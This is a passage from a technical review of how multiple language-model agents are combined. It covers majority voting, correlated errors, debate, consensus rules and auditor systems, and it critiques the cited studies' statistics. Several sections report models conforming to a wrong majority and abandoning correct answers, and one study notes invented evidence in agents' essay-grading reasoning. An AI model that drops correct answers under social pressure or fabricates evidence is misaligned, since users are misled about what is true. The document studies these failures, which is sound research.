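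Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because test writers make wrong options tempting on purpose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate model may prefer a wrong option that is close to the right one. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, since accurate models would agree on the answer that the key wrongly rejects. A tempting wrong option harms a vote equally whatever makes it tempting, but errors in the key would make the models appear to share more mistakes than they do.

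Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading another, the judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even more agreement on wrong answers. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

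At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure does not support Manrique and colleagues' inference that the models collectively know the answers. When 14 models choose the same wrong option and one chooses the correct one, that one may have been lucky. Manrique and colleagues also tested only a majority vote, so their results do not support their inference that no rule can recover the answers without an answer key.

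The paper's claim that majority voting "does not help" is true only in comparison with the best models. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6%. The vote scored nearly ten points higher and would have ranked fifth among them. Fifteen independent voters of that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair to every model. Two, for instance, referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include.

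### A floor under the error rate

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that shared errors can set a limit that no number of agents will overcome. In their model, each agent has a hidden score for each two-way question:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Each agent's score on a question combines two random draws from a standard normal distribution. All agents share one draw, and each has its own second draw. The latent correlation ρ determines how much of the score comes from the shared draw. An agent answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold, which is set to match its overall error rate.

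With very many agents, their own parts cancel out, and the result depends only on the shared part. If the shared part is low enough, more than half of the agents are wrong. The probability of this is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

where a is the accuracy of one agent and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve is below x. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured among 12 models on medical exam questions. Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, and dividing by √0.55 gives −1.13. The probability of a draw below −1.13 is about 13%. Even an infinite panel would be wrong 13% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

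Latent correlation and the error correlation r are on different scales. For agents that are right half the time, a latent correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an r of 0.37, so the figures from Turkmen and colleagues and from Kohli are closer than they look.

The limit holds for every rule that uses only the votes, including weighted ones, as long as the two answers are equally likely, all agents are equally accurate, every pair of agents has the same latent correlation, and errors do not depend on which answer is true. Real panels do not satisfy these conditions exactly, so their limit may be higher or lower. The theorem does not cover rules that also examine the agents' evidence, because they use information that the votes do not contain.

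In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) derived the same formula for majority voting and measured the latent correlation among 28 models. They used 174,384 votes from four yes-or-no tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. Samples of the same model had an average latent correlation of 0.84, and taking the majority of three such samples hardly reduced the panel's losses. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

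Results vary widely around these averages. Li and Hai calculated that for agents with 80% accuracy, a panel of unlimited size would retain 21% of a single agent's errors at the low end of the measured correlations and 90% at the high end. Measuring the correlations before choosing a panel could therefore reduce errors much more than simply adding models.

### Polling without a way to check

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling makes answers more truthful when no program can check them. They drew 25 answers to each question from each of five open models, which ranged from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B. They then combined the answers, both within each model and across all five, using these rules:

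- a majority vote
- the single most confident answer
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the model expected each answer to be
- the Surprisingly Popular rule

Every question had two possible answers. Thirty-five came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 100 each came from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training.

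No rule for combining answers consistently beat a single answer. On the forecasting questions, all of them stayed near 50%. Stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy and almost as closely related to agreement among the answers, so weighting by confidence tended to reinforce the majority answer. Making sampling more random did not help much either, since raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

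The samples are too small to rule out useful gains. On BoolQ, a majority vote raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% (95% interval 72% to 88%), and confidence weights raised that of GPT-OSS-120B from 80.1% to 84.0% (95% interval 76% to 90%). Either gain could be real or due to chance. Even a reliable three-point gain would be hard to detect in this experiment.

On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The exam's creators had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, so a yes-or-no question was much more likely to be included if models favoured the wrong answer. This selection makes shared misconceptions look more common than they would be among ordinary questions.

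The Com2Sense results look like a scoring error. For three of the four models listed, the majority vote scored more than 23 points below the average single answer. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, fell from 62.5% to 38.9%. Such a drop is possible only if the 25 samples split almost evenly on many questions. In that case the most common answer should have changed often between the two temperatures, but it changed in only 1.5% of cases.

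The paper's accounts of the Surprisingly Popular rule also conflict. According to the main text, the rule usually chose the wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam, and choosing the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. According to the appendix, the rule produced "large gains" on that exam and lowered accuracy on BoolQ. The results for individual models do not support the appendix. The rule scored between 8% and 29% on the exam, about the same as single answers, and on BoolQ it beat the average single answer for four of the five models. The 80% is also less remarkable than it sounds, because reversing almost any rule does well when most answers are wrong. For example, reversing GPT-OSS-120B's majority vote would have been right 91% of the time.

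Two-way questions are in one respect the least favourable setting for polling, because any two wrong agents must give the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable. Voting may work in mathematics because many wrong answers are possible there, so errors can scatter. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue instead that it works because a checker can filter out wrong answers. This may be the weaker explanation, since a plain vote uses no checker and still raised accuracy by more than ten points in the confidence-training experiment of Wang, Zuo and colleagues, whose benchmarks included mathematics. Errors in mathematics do not always scatter, however. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models converged on the same wrong answer on 53% of the MATH benchmark problems that several of them got wrong.

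In their most original test, they showed the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though there was no right answer. Agreement between some pairs reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for B would not produce this result on its own. The models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in them.

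The control shows that models can agree without any shared knowledge of the subject, but not how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause. The value of 0.35 was the highest, not a typical one.

The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, and more cautious wording. The earlier abstract states that extra sampling "cannot" improve truthfulness without a checker, while the lay summary of the conference version states that it "usually does not", which fits the data better. The summary also suggests treating agreement as a possible sign that a question needs checking. In Kohli's results, however, errors were about four times as common when the judges disagreed as when they were unanimous.

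### Better panels

Identifying the best single model again requires an answer key, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. In Kohli's study, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. An operator without an answer key should compare the panel with a typical judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average.

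Weights can also help when agents share errors. Estimated weights beat a majority vote in nearly all the comparisons by Ai and colleagues, and reliability weights beat an unweighted vote in both groups of models in *Wavering Oracles*. In the smaller group, the unweighted vote was right 73.7% of the time and the best single model 78.8%. A method that used questions with known answers to estimate which models were reliable reached 79.7%. These gains are modest, but they are evidence that the choice of rule matters.

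Changing the number of votes required can help when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In code review, for instance, approving a faulty program may be much worse than rejecting a sound one, so the panel might require four approvals out of five. Li and Hai chose such thresholds using half of their questions and tested them on the other half. Compared with a simple majority, which ignores how serious each kind of mistake is, thresholds that took this into account reduced the average loss by 12.9%. Modelling the error correlations as well brought the reduction to 15.7%.

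An operator can also choose models whose errors differ. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, several models in that panel may add little to one another. On the medical questions, four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI, and choosing by accuracy alone gave an error rate of 17.0%. Choosing each new model for what it would add to those already chosen led to a selection from four companies and reduced the error rate to 16.3%. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) likewise reports better results from choosing for both accuracy and dissimilar errors than for accuracy alone.

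Choosing models whose predictions differ does not by itself reduce errors. Another method in the experiment by Turkmen and colleagues penalised models for giving similar predictions. The second model it selected was a small Llama model that was right only 66% of the time, and the method's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%, higher than when models were chosen by accuracy alone.

Giving each model family one vote is a simpler precaution. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, explains when this should beat a plain count: errors must be more alike within families than between them, each family must be right more often than not, and some families must have more members on the panel than others. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 between them. Kohli found almost no such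 gap on MNLI, so giving each family one vote would have done little there.

Choosing models with different training may reduce shared errors more than choosing models from different companies. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) studied forecasting and found that most leading models made very similar predictions. Grok 4 and a model given extra training for the experiment differed more. With five forecasts allowed per question, the best plan divided them among the specially trained model, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

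Even a much more diverse panel would be worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. If the average correlation among Kohli's nine judges fell by half, to about 0.20, they would be worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list three changes that might make answers more truthful: separate training, new information (from retrieved documents, tools or human feedback), and checkers trained on evidence with known labels. New information can correct a misconception that every model learned in training, which counting their votes cannot do. It can also introduce a shared error if all the agents retrieve the same mistaken page.

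## Agents that read and revise one another's answers

A vote can only choose among the answers that agents have given. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and may change their own, so one agent with a sound argument could persuade the rest. Accuracy rises only if the agents correct more answers than they change from right to wrong.

### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave debate the form that many later experiments follow:

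1. Each agent answers the question on its own and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the others' responses, with an instruction to use them as advice and write an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote among the last answers decides.

In later versions of the debate, each agent may read all the others' answers or only those of a few neighbours, or a central agent may collect the responses. One agent may propose an answer while another criticises it. A judge may replace the final vote, or the agents may continue until they all agree.

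In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used a facilitator to handle disagreements in a council of five GPT-4 instances. One exam question asked how a healthy woman's cardiovascular reflexes change when she lies down. Three members said her carotid pressure sensors would become more active. The other two said the sensors' activity would fall or stay level, because the body keeps blood pressure steady. The facilitator summarised both positions, asked whether such regulation would really reduce the sensors' activity, and put the exam question to the council again.

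Debates use more computing than a single round of answers, which makes their gains hard to interpret. Five agents that revise their answers twice write 15 answers. If the final vote beats a vote among the five first answers, the cause may be the exchange of arguments or just the extra computing. A vote among 15 independent answers is a stricter comparison, but most of the experiments below don't include it.

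### What voting achieves without discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of debate's benefit comes from voting. Groups of five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and judgments of chatbot responses. The researchers took a vote on the first answers, then ran debates with two, three or five rounds and three patterns of communication. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For debate, it shows the best of the nine settings for each model.

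| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Voting on the first answers gained 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama. The best debates, which also ended in a vote, gained only 1.7 and 7.9. On these averages, discussion before the vote reduced the gain. Voting therefore accounts for more than all of the gains from debate, whereas the abstract of *Debate or Vote* attributes most of them to voting.

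For Qwen, that loss comes almost entirely from the arithmetic test. The vote on first answers got 99% of the 100 sums right, while the debate with the best overall average got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the same debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote is still about two points ahead when arithmetic is excluded. Discussion seems to have added nothing on most of these tests and to have greatly reduced accuracy on arithmetic.

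A limit on response length may have caused the damage. The agents could write at most 512 tokens and had to put their answer at the end, so an agent that reviewed four other solutions at length might have run out of space before reaching its answer.

The way answers are formatted and extracted can reverse a comparison between debate and voting. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems with an earlier study's method, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may therefore have come from programs that failed to find correct answers in the agents' first responses.

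Voting did not always outscore debate. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within a percentage point of the vote on all four benchmarks tested.

### Why discussion can leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model that works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same kind. The share of right balls was 3/5 before the draw. Afterwards it is 4/6 with probability 3/5, and 3/6 with probability 2/5. The expected share is

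3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

The same calculation applies to every later draw, so the share is a martingale and its expected value never changes. The actual share does change, and early draws have a lasting influence because each one changes the odds of the next. If the drawing continues indefinitely, wrong balls end up in the majority in about 31% of such urns.

In the model of debate, each agent has its own urn, with balls for every possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball for each answer it saw, including its own. Its expected belief in the right answer stays constant if the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief in that answer as it does. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another, but may not hold for agents arranged in a line or a ring.

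Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when it makes no individual agent less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes all five agree but leaves each agent's accuracy at 60%, the vote's accuracy falls to 60%.

Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the agents' average accuracy over five rounds, and on most benchmarks it hardly changed. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was an exception, falling from 49% to 40%. Their figures start at round 1, which appears to follow the first exchange. A single Qwen agent was right on 81% of the arithmetic questions, but the debating agents averaged only 54% in round 1. If round 1 does follow the first exchange, that exchange caused a large loss in accuracy, and accuracy was stable only afterward.

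### What has to be different for debate to help

In the urn model, an agent adds a ball for each answer it reads, whether the answer is right or wrong and however sound the argument behind it. Debate can raise expected accuracy only if agents depart from this model by switching to right answers more often than the share of the group giving those answers would predict.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model evidence as balls in an urn, and an agent that examines the arguments adds more balls. Belief in the right answer rises only if the right answer's share of the new balls is larger than its current share of the urn. If the urn holds three right balls and two wrong ones, adding two right balls raises the share of right balls from 60% to 71%. Adding one of each kind lowers it to 57%, so checking that is no better than a coin toss harms a group that is already mostly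 right.

Choi and colleagues tried to improve debate by changing its rules. Under one rule, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. Under another, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. In two-round debates where every agent read all the others' answers, each rule raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still below the 76.9% for voting without debate. The rules seem to have helped mainly by making the discussion less likely to overturn the first vote.

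They also used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, and accuracy reached 82.9% over five rounds. No real system could do this, and the figure overstates what better arguments could achieve, because an agent that guesses again in every round will sometimes be right by chance, and this rule keeps all of those guesses.

### Right answers abandoned

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate can make groups less accurate. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small and now dated models. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five repetitions, and then debated for two rounds. The final vote was less accurate than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 comparisons.

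Accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell by 0.8 to 8.0 points in all ten groups. The largest drop on any test was on the MMLU exam questions, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Many of the other changes were small compared with the variation between repetitions, so the count of 21 is weaker evidence than the large losses and the consistent decline on CommonSenseQA.

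Debate worked better on mathematics, where six of the ten groups improved on GSM8K. The accuracy of a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. Before the debate, the two weaker Llama agents could outvote GPT-4o-mini, and reading its solutions evidently helped them. The group still scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone, which reached 93.2%.

Wynn and colleagues also found that individual agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This could happen even if the agents found good arguments more convincing than bad ones, because an accurate agent has more right answers to lose. If an agent starts out right on 80% of questions, the rate at which it corrects wrong answers must be at least four times the rate at which it abandons right ones, or its accuracy will fall. If it corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons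 10% of its right ones, its accuracy drops from 80% to 78%.

The agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely as more agents agreed with them. The prompt may have contributed by asking for an "updated answer" in light of the other agents' reasoning. In a further test, the instructions promised a payoff for each correct answer and told the agents to maximise it, but gave them no new way to tell whether an answer was correct. This did not noticeably reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

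### Groups that start mostly wrong

Models can abandon a correct answer because others disagree, even when the others give no arguments. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), Hu had models answer a multiple-choice question, then showed them only how many others had chosen a different option. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched to the reverse after seeing that three others had all chosen it. Panels that were unanimously wrong caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as mixed panels.

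Hu then let groups of agents revise their answers for three rounds. The table shows the range of the groups' final accuracy across runs. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Benchmark | Groups that started mostly wrong | Groups that started mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0–32% | 71–100% |
| ARC | 0–36% | 94–100% |

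Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups that mixed different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71% to 77% of their best member. A minority with the right answer lost to the majority in 71% to 100% of cases, though each run had only 5 to 21 such cases.

A plain vote would also have failed on most questions where most of the agents started out wrong, so the table does not measure how much harm the revisions did. The revisions clearly turned divided groups into unanimous ones, removing disagreement that could have warned a user of a problem. The agents also gave no reasons for their answers, so the experiment tests conformity more than debate. A minority that could present a good argument might have done better.

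Hu points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking only the harmful revisions requires determining whether that answer was right. Confidence weighting has the same problem. The best signals from the models' stated confidence, token probabilities and activations had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. In a simulation of groups that began with at least four wrong agents for every right one, a filter with an AUROC of 0.89 left 41% of the groups stuck on a wrong consensus, and reducing that to 5% required an AUROC of about 0.96.

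A simple text classifier given Qwen's reasons for changing its answers did about as well as guessing at telling harmful changes from helpful ones (AUROC 0.46).

Hu counts every move away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even when the new answer is also wrong, so a filter that keeps all of those changes would keep some useless ones. This does not undermine the main point that an agent's existing uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should change its answer.

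### A council that repaired its majority

The medical council described earlier is the clearest example of a benefit from discussion. Shaikh and colleagues gave it 325 sample questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Its five members disagreed on 65 questions in the first round and discussed them until they all gave the same answer. The table compares the first-round majority with the final consensus on those 65 questions.

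| First-round majority | Consensus right | Consensus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 2 |
| Wrong | 10 | 9 |

Discussion corrected 10 of the 19 wrong majority answers and turned two right ones wrong. The article's text mentions only one of those two losses, but its table shows both. If corrections and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to two, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time, so the benefit is probably real. The council ended with 308 right answers, compared with 298 for the first-round majority by one of the article's counts and about 300 by the table above, a modest gain of roughly three percentage points at most.

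The council never reached the right answer when all five members started out wrong, even when their wrong answers differed. Discussion apparently spread right answers that some member already had but never produced new ones.

Some of the repairs might have happened without discussion. Each round of revision produced five more answers, and disputed questions took an average of 2.4 to 4.1 rounds, depending on the stage of the exam. The members therefore wrote about 12 to 20 answers to each disputed question. On a question that GPT-4 gets right 60% of the time, raising the number of independent votes from five to 15 would cut the majority's error rate from 32% to 21%. Extra votes would have repaired some of the wrong majorities that came from bad luck in the first five samples. Shaikh and colleagues do not report a larger independent vote, so it is unclear how many of the ten repairs needed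 discussion.

Unanimous answers were also less reliable when the agents reached them through discussion. The five agents were wrong about 3% of the time when they all agreed from the start, but on 11 of 65 questions (17%) when they came to agree through discussion. Much of the difference must come from the disputed questions being harder. Still, if a system reports only that "all five agents agree", users can't tell whether the agents agreed before or after discussion.

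### Stopping at a vote or at consensus

The council had to continue until it was unanimous, whereas most debates end with a vote after a set number of rounds. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of ending a debate in *Voting or Consensus?*. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. More rounds of discussion before a vote lowered performance.

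Delaying a vote can hurt, possibly because every round makes the agents more alike, as in the urn model, so the vote has fewer independent errors to cancel. Voting may do better on reasoning tasks because wrong answers vary more there. A consensus rule may suit factual questions better if it makes an agent that knows a fact repeat it until the others accept it. But such a rule would spread a confidently stated misconception just as well, and 2.8% is a small margin for choosing a design.

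### Agreeing without changing position

A consensus rule has to detect agreement, and agents' own reports of it can be misleading. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three recent models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions about politics and society. Each turn, the models were instructed to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the committee, members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones.

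The agents' answers changed far less than their tone. At the end of a debate, agents still held their original option in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Their declarations of agreement would mostly reflect the tone of the system's prompts, so the system should ask each agent for its answer again and count that as its vote.

These models appear less likely to change their answers than the small models Wynn and colleagues tested. The comparison is loose because opinion questions have no right answer, which gives an agent less reason to change its own. Under the urn model, debate neither helps nor hurts if agents never change their answers, because the final vote is the same as the first.

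### The critic's confidence

In some debates, one agent acts as a critic and looks for errors. The system could give the critic's confident objections more weight if the critic were more confident when its objections were sound. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was the case in a debate about essay grades. One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a range of scores, and another looked for flaws in the first agent's reading of the essay. GPT-5-mini rated the quality of both agents' reasoning.

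Confidence, measured from token probabilities, correlated more strongly with the rated quality of reasoning for the proposer (average 0.335) than for the critic, whose job was to find mistakes (0.177). It was also better at detecting serious failures, such as invented evidence, in the proposer's text (AUROC 0.804) than in the critic's (0.634).

All of these figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues calculated many confidence measures from different parts of each response and reported the strongest correlation for each quality. The difference between the agents is more credible than the correlations themselves, because both agents' figures were selected this way. The results cover only essay grading. They also do not show how often the critic's objections were correct, because another model judged quality.

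### Debate against the same number of votes

Zhao and colleagues compared voting with debate on similar budgets. They took a vote among 20 independent answers, and ran debates in which four agents answered over five rounds, scoring each debate by the vote after round 3. They tested Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B on eight tests covering mathematics, science and five exam subjects. Debate averaged 74.8% against 71.6% for voting with Qwen, and 60.1% against 58.2% with OLMo.

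With Qwen, most of debate's advantage over voting came from 60 questions about morality, on which debate was right 50% of the time and voting 30%. Across the other seven tests, the average advantage was only 0.8 points. Varying the voters helped more on morality than debate did. The researchers made copies of Qwen by slightly altering its weights at random, then chose the copies that did best on training questions. A vote among 20 of these copies was right on 70% of the morality questions. With OLMo, debate scored lower than voting on both mathematics tests and gained most on accounting and computer science.

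The comparison has two other weaknesses. Voting and debate used different sampling settings, which alone can change accuracy. Equal numbers of answers also don't mean equal computation, because a debating agent must read the other agents' answers too. Qian mentions a study by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) that gave the methods equal budgets. Debate or merging did better at some budget levels, and voting among one model's samples did better at others.

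In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the gain from debate came from the discussion or from the judge that decided the final answer. They applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, to the agents' answers after every round. The table shows the average over four groups of agents and five benchmarks.

| Answers used | Final step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Vote only | 76.1% |
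| First answers | Vote, then judge | 76.5% |
| After round 2 | Vote, then judge | 78.3% |
| After round 3 | Vote, then judge | 78.5% |

The judge added 0.4 points to the vote on first answers, and three rounds of revision added another 2.1, so most of the gain did not come from the judge. But the agents had used more computation by round 3, and a model may change its answer simply because it is asked again. A cleaner test would compare these agents with ones that revise their answers the same number of times without seeing the others'.

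Zhao and colleagues divide the gain from debate into three parts: right answers recovered from a minority, right answers that no agent held at first, and right majority answers that debate turned wrong. In the medical council, these numbered ten, zero and two. On one mathematics benchmark, OLMo's first vote missed an available right answer on 3% to 6% of questions, but the agents made too little use of these answers, and the debates still scored below that vote.

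The case for debate depends mainly on whether agents can recognise a right answer when they see one. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took questions on which the agents had given both right and wrong answers, and showed one agent three short messages supporting the right one. Its average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%. The agent may simply have conformed, since three messages supporting a wrong answer might have been just as persuasive.

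Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, with every mention of the answer removed. The correct reasoning left the agent more favourable to the right answer in all four combinations of model and benchmark. They take this as evidence that the agents respond to truth, but it shows only that the agents respond to the content of an argument. An agent that accepted every argument it read would also move towards the right answer after correct reasoning and towards a wrong one after incorrect reasoning. To distinguish responding to truth from accepting every argument, an experiment would have to compare how often a sound argument makes an agent abandon a wrong answer with how often an equally fluent but unsound one makes it abandon a right answer.

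## Checking reasons and sources instead of counting answers

In a debate, each agent has to recognise a good argument. Another design gives this job to a separate checker, which examines the agents' reasons or sources and may choose an answer that only one agent gave.

Agreement among agents is indirect evidence for an answer, and it is weak evidence when the agents share errors. A calculation or a passage from a source supports an answer equally well no matter how many agents repeat it. A checker that evaluates this kind of evidence can choose one agent's answer over the majority's, provided it can tell good evidence from bad.

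### Finding where the reasoning splits

In one GSM8K problem, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni, and the task is to work out how many pizzas to buy. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so the answer is three of each. In one run, two of three agents got this wrong. One added the two kinds of slices together, so it could not divide each kind by the number of slices in that pizza. Another counted a seventh eater, Kate, who is mentioned in the problem but is not one of the six friends eating pizza.

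AgentAuditor, the system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, looks for the points where such solutions part:

1. It cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps and converts each step into a vector.
2. It builds a tree from the steps. A step that is close enough in meaning to an existing one joins it, and any other step starts a new branch.
3. At each split, it shows a language model, the auditor, the reasoning that the branches share and the next few steps of each.
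4. The auditor picks the branch with the sounder facts and logic and the better fit to the problem's conditions. The system follows that branch to the next split, and so on until it reaches an answer.

A wrong choice at any split can discard the right answer. If the right path passes three splits and the auditor chooses correctly 80% of the time, the auditor follows that path to the end only 51% of the time. The system therefore keeps several branches open when the auditor is unsure and compares the complete solutions at the end. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed this safeguard.

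The tree can also miss a disagreement. It might merge the steps "six friends" and "seven friends" because they are close in meaning, and the auditor would then never compare them.

### Right majorities and right minorities

The researchers replaced the final vote with AgentAuditor in five multi-agent systems built on small Llama and Qwen models. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than with a majority vote, and 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than with a general judge that read every solution in full. The gains over voting were smaller when the agents were better. On GSM8K, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

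These averages combine questions where the auditor chose a correct minority answer with questions where it rejected a correct majority answer. The table shows the two cases separately, with the percentage of questions on which each method chose the right answer. AMC is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
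|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| General judge | 89.6 | 6.7 (probably 56.7) | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

The judge's 6.7% looks like a misprint, because the paper's text puts AgentAuditor's lead over the judge at roughly nine points on both benchmarks. The AMC figures may rest on very few questions, since nine and eight right answers out of 11 would give 81.8% and 72.7%.

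On GSM8K, AgentAuditor rejects the correct answer in 2.7% of cases where the majority is right and recovers it in 65.4% of cases where only a minority is right. It therefore beats a vote as long as there is at least one case with a correct minority for every 24 with a correct majority. The general judge, which recovers 56.7% of correct minority answers, would need about one for every five. A checker that often recovers correct minority answers can still do worse than a vote if it rejects too many correct majority answers.

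This happened to the general judge on 3,000 questions from the TriviaQA trivia benchmark. The vote among three agents was correct on 59.9% of them, the judge on 58.5% and a trained AgentAuditor on 63.4%. The published percentages imply that the judge chose about 152 correct minority answers, more than AgentAuditor's 137, but also rejected about 192 correct majority answers, while AgentAuditor rejected only about 32.

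On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the vote scored 29.8%, the judge 30.5% and AgentAuditor 34.2%. No selection method could have done very well on MuSiQue, because for 83% of the questions the vote got wrong, none of the three agents had given the right answer. On TriviaQA, this was true of 76% of the questions the vote got wrong.

### Training on the majority's failures

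A language model acting as auditor may favor the more popular branch. To counter this, the researchers collected questions on which the majority was wrong and at least one agent was right. They located the first split between the correct branch and the popular wrong one, then trained the auditor to prefer the correct branch. Their examples included the number of agents behind each branch so that the auditor would learn not to rely on it. Compared with standard preference training, this raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points on GSM8K and 1.2 to 1.8 points on AMC.

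In such examples, the right branch is always the less popular of the two, so an auditor could score perfectly by always choosing that branch without reading the reasoning. The 97.3% in the table suggests that the auditor did not simply learn this shortcut. A later version of *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* nevertheless uses any split at which one branch leads to the right answer, balances the examples so that popularity does not predict which branch is right, and shuffles the order of the branches. Shuffling the branches again at test time changed accuracy by less than one point, although it reversed 12% of the decisions on MuSiQue and 6% on TriviaQA.

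The training also treats a branch as good if it ends in the right answer. The hand-labelled traces in *GRACE* showed that reasoning with a false step can still reach the right answer, so the auditor probably learns to prefer some flawed reasoning. The experiments scored only final answers, so they do not measure how often the chosen solution contained a false statement.

### A guarantee for panels of judges

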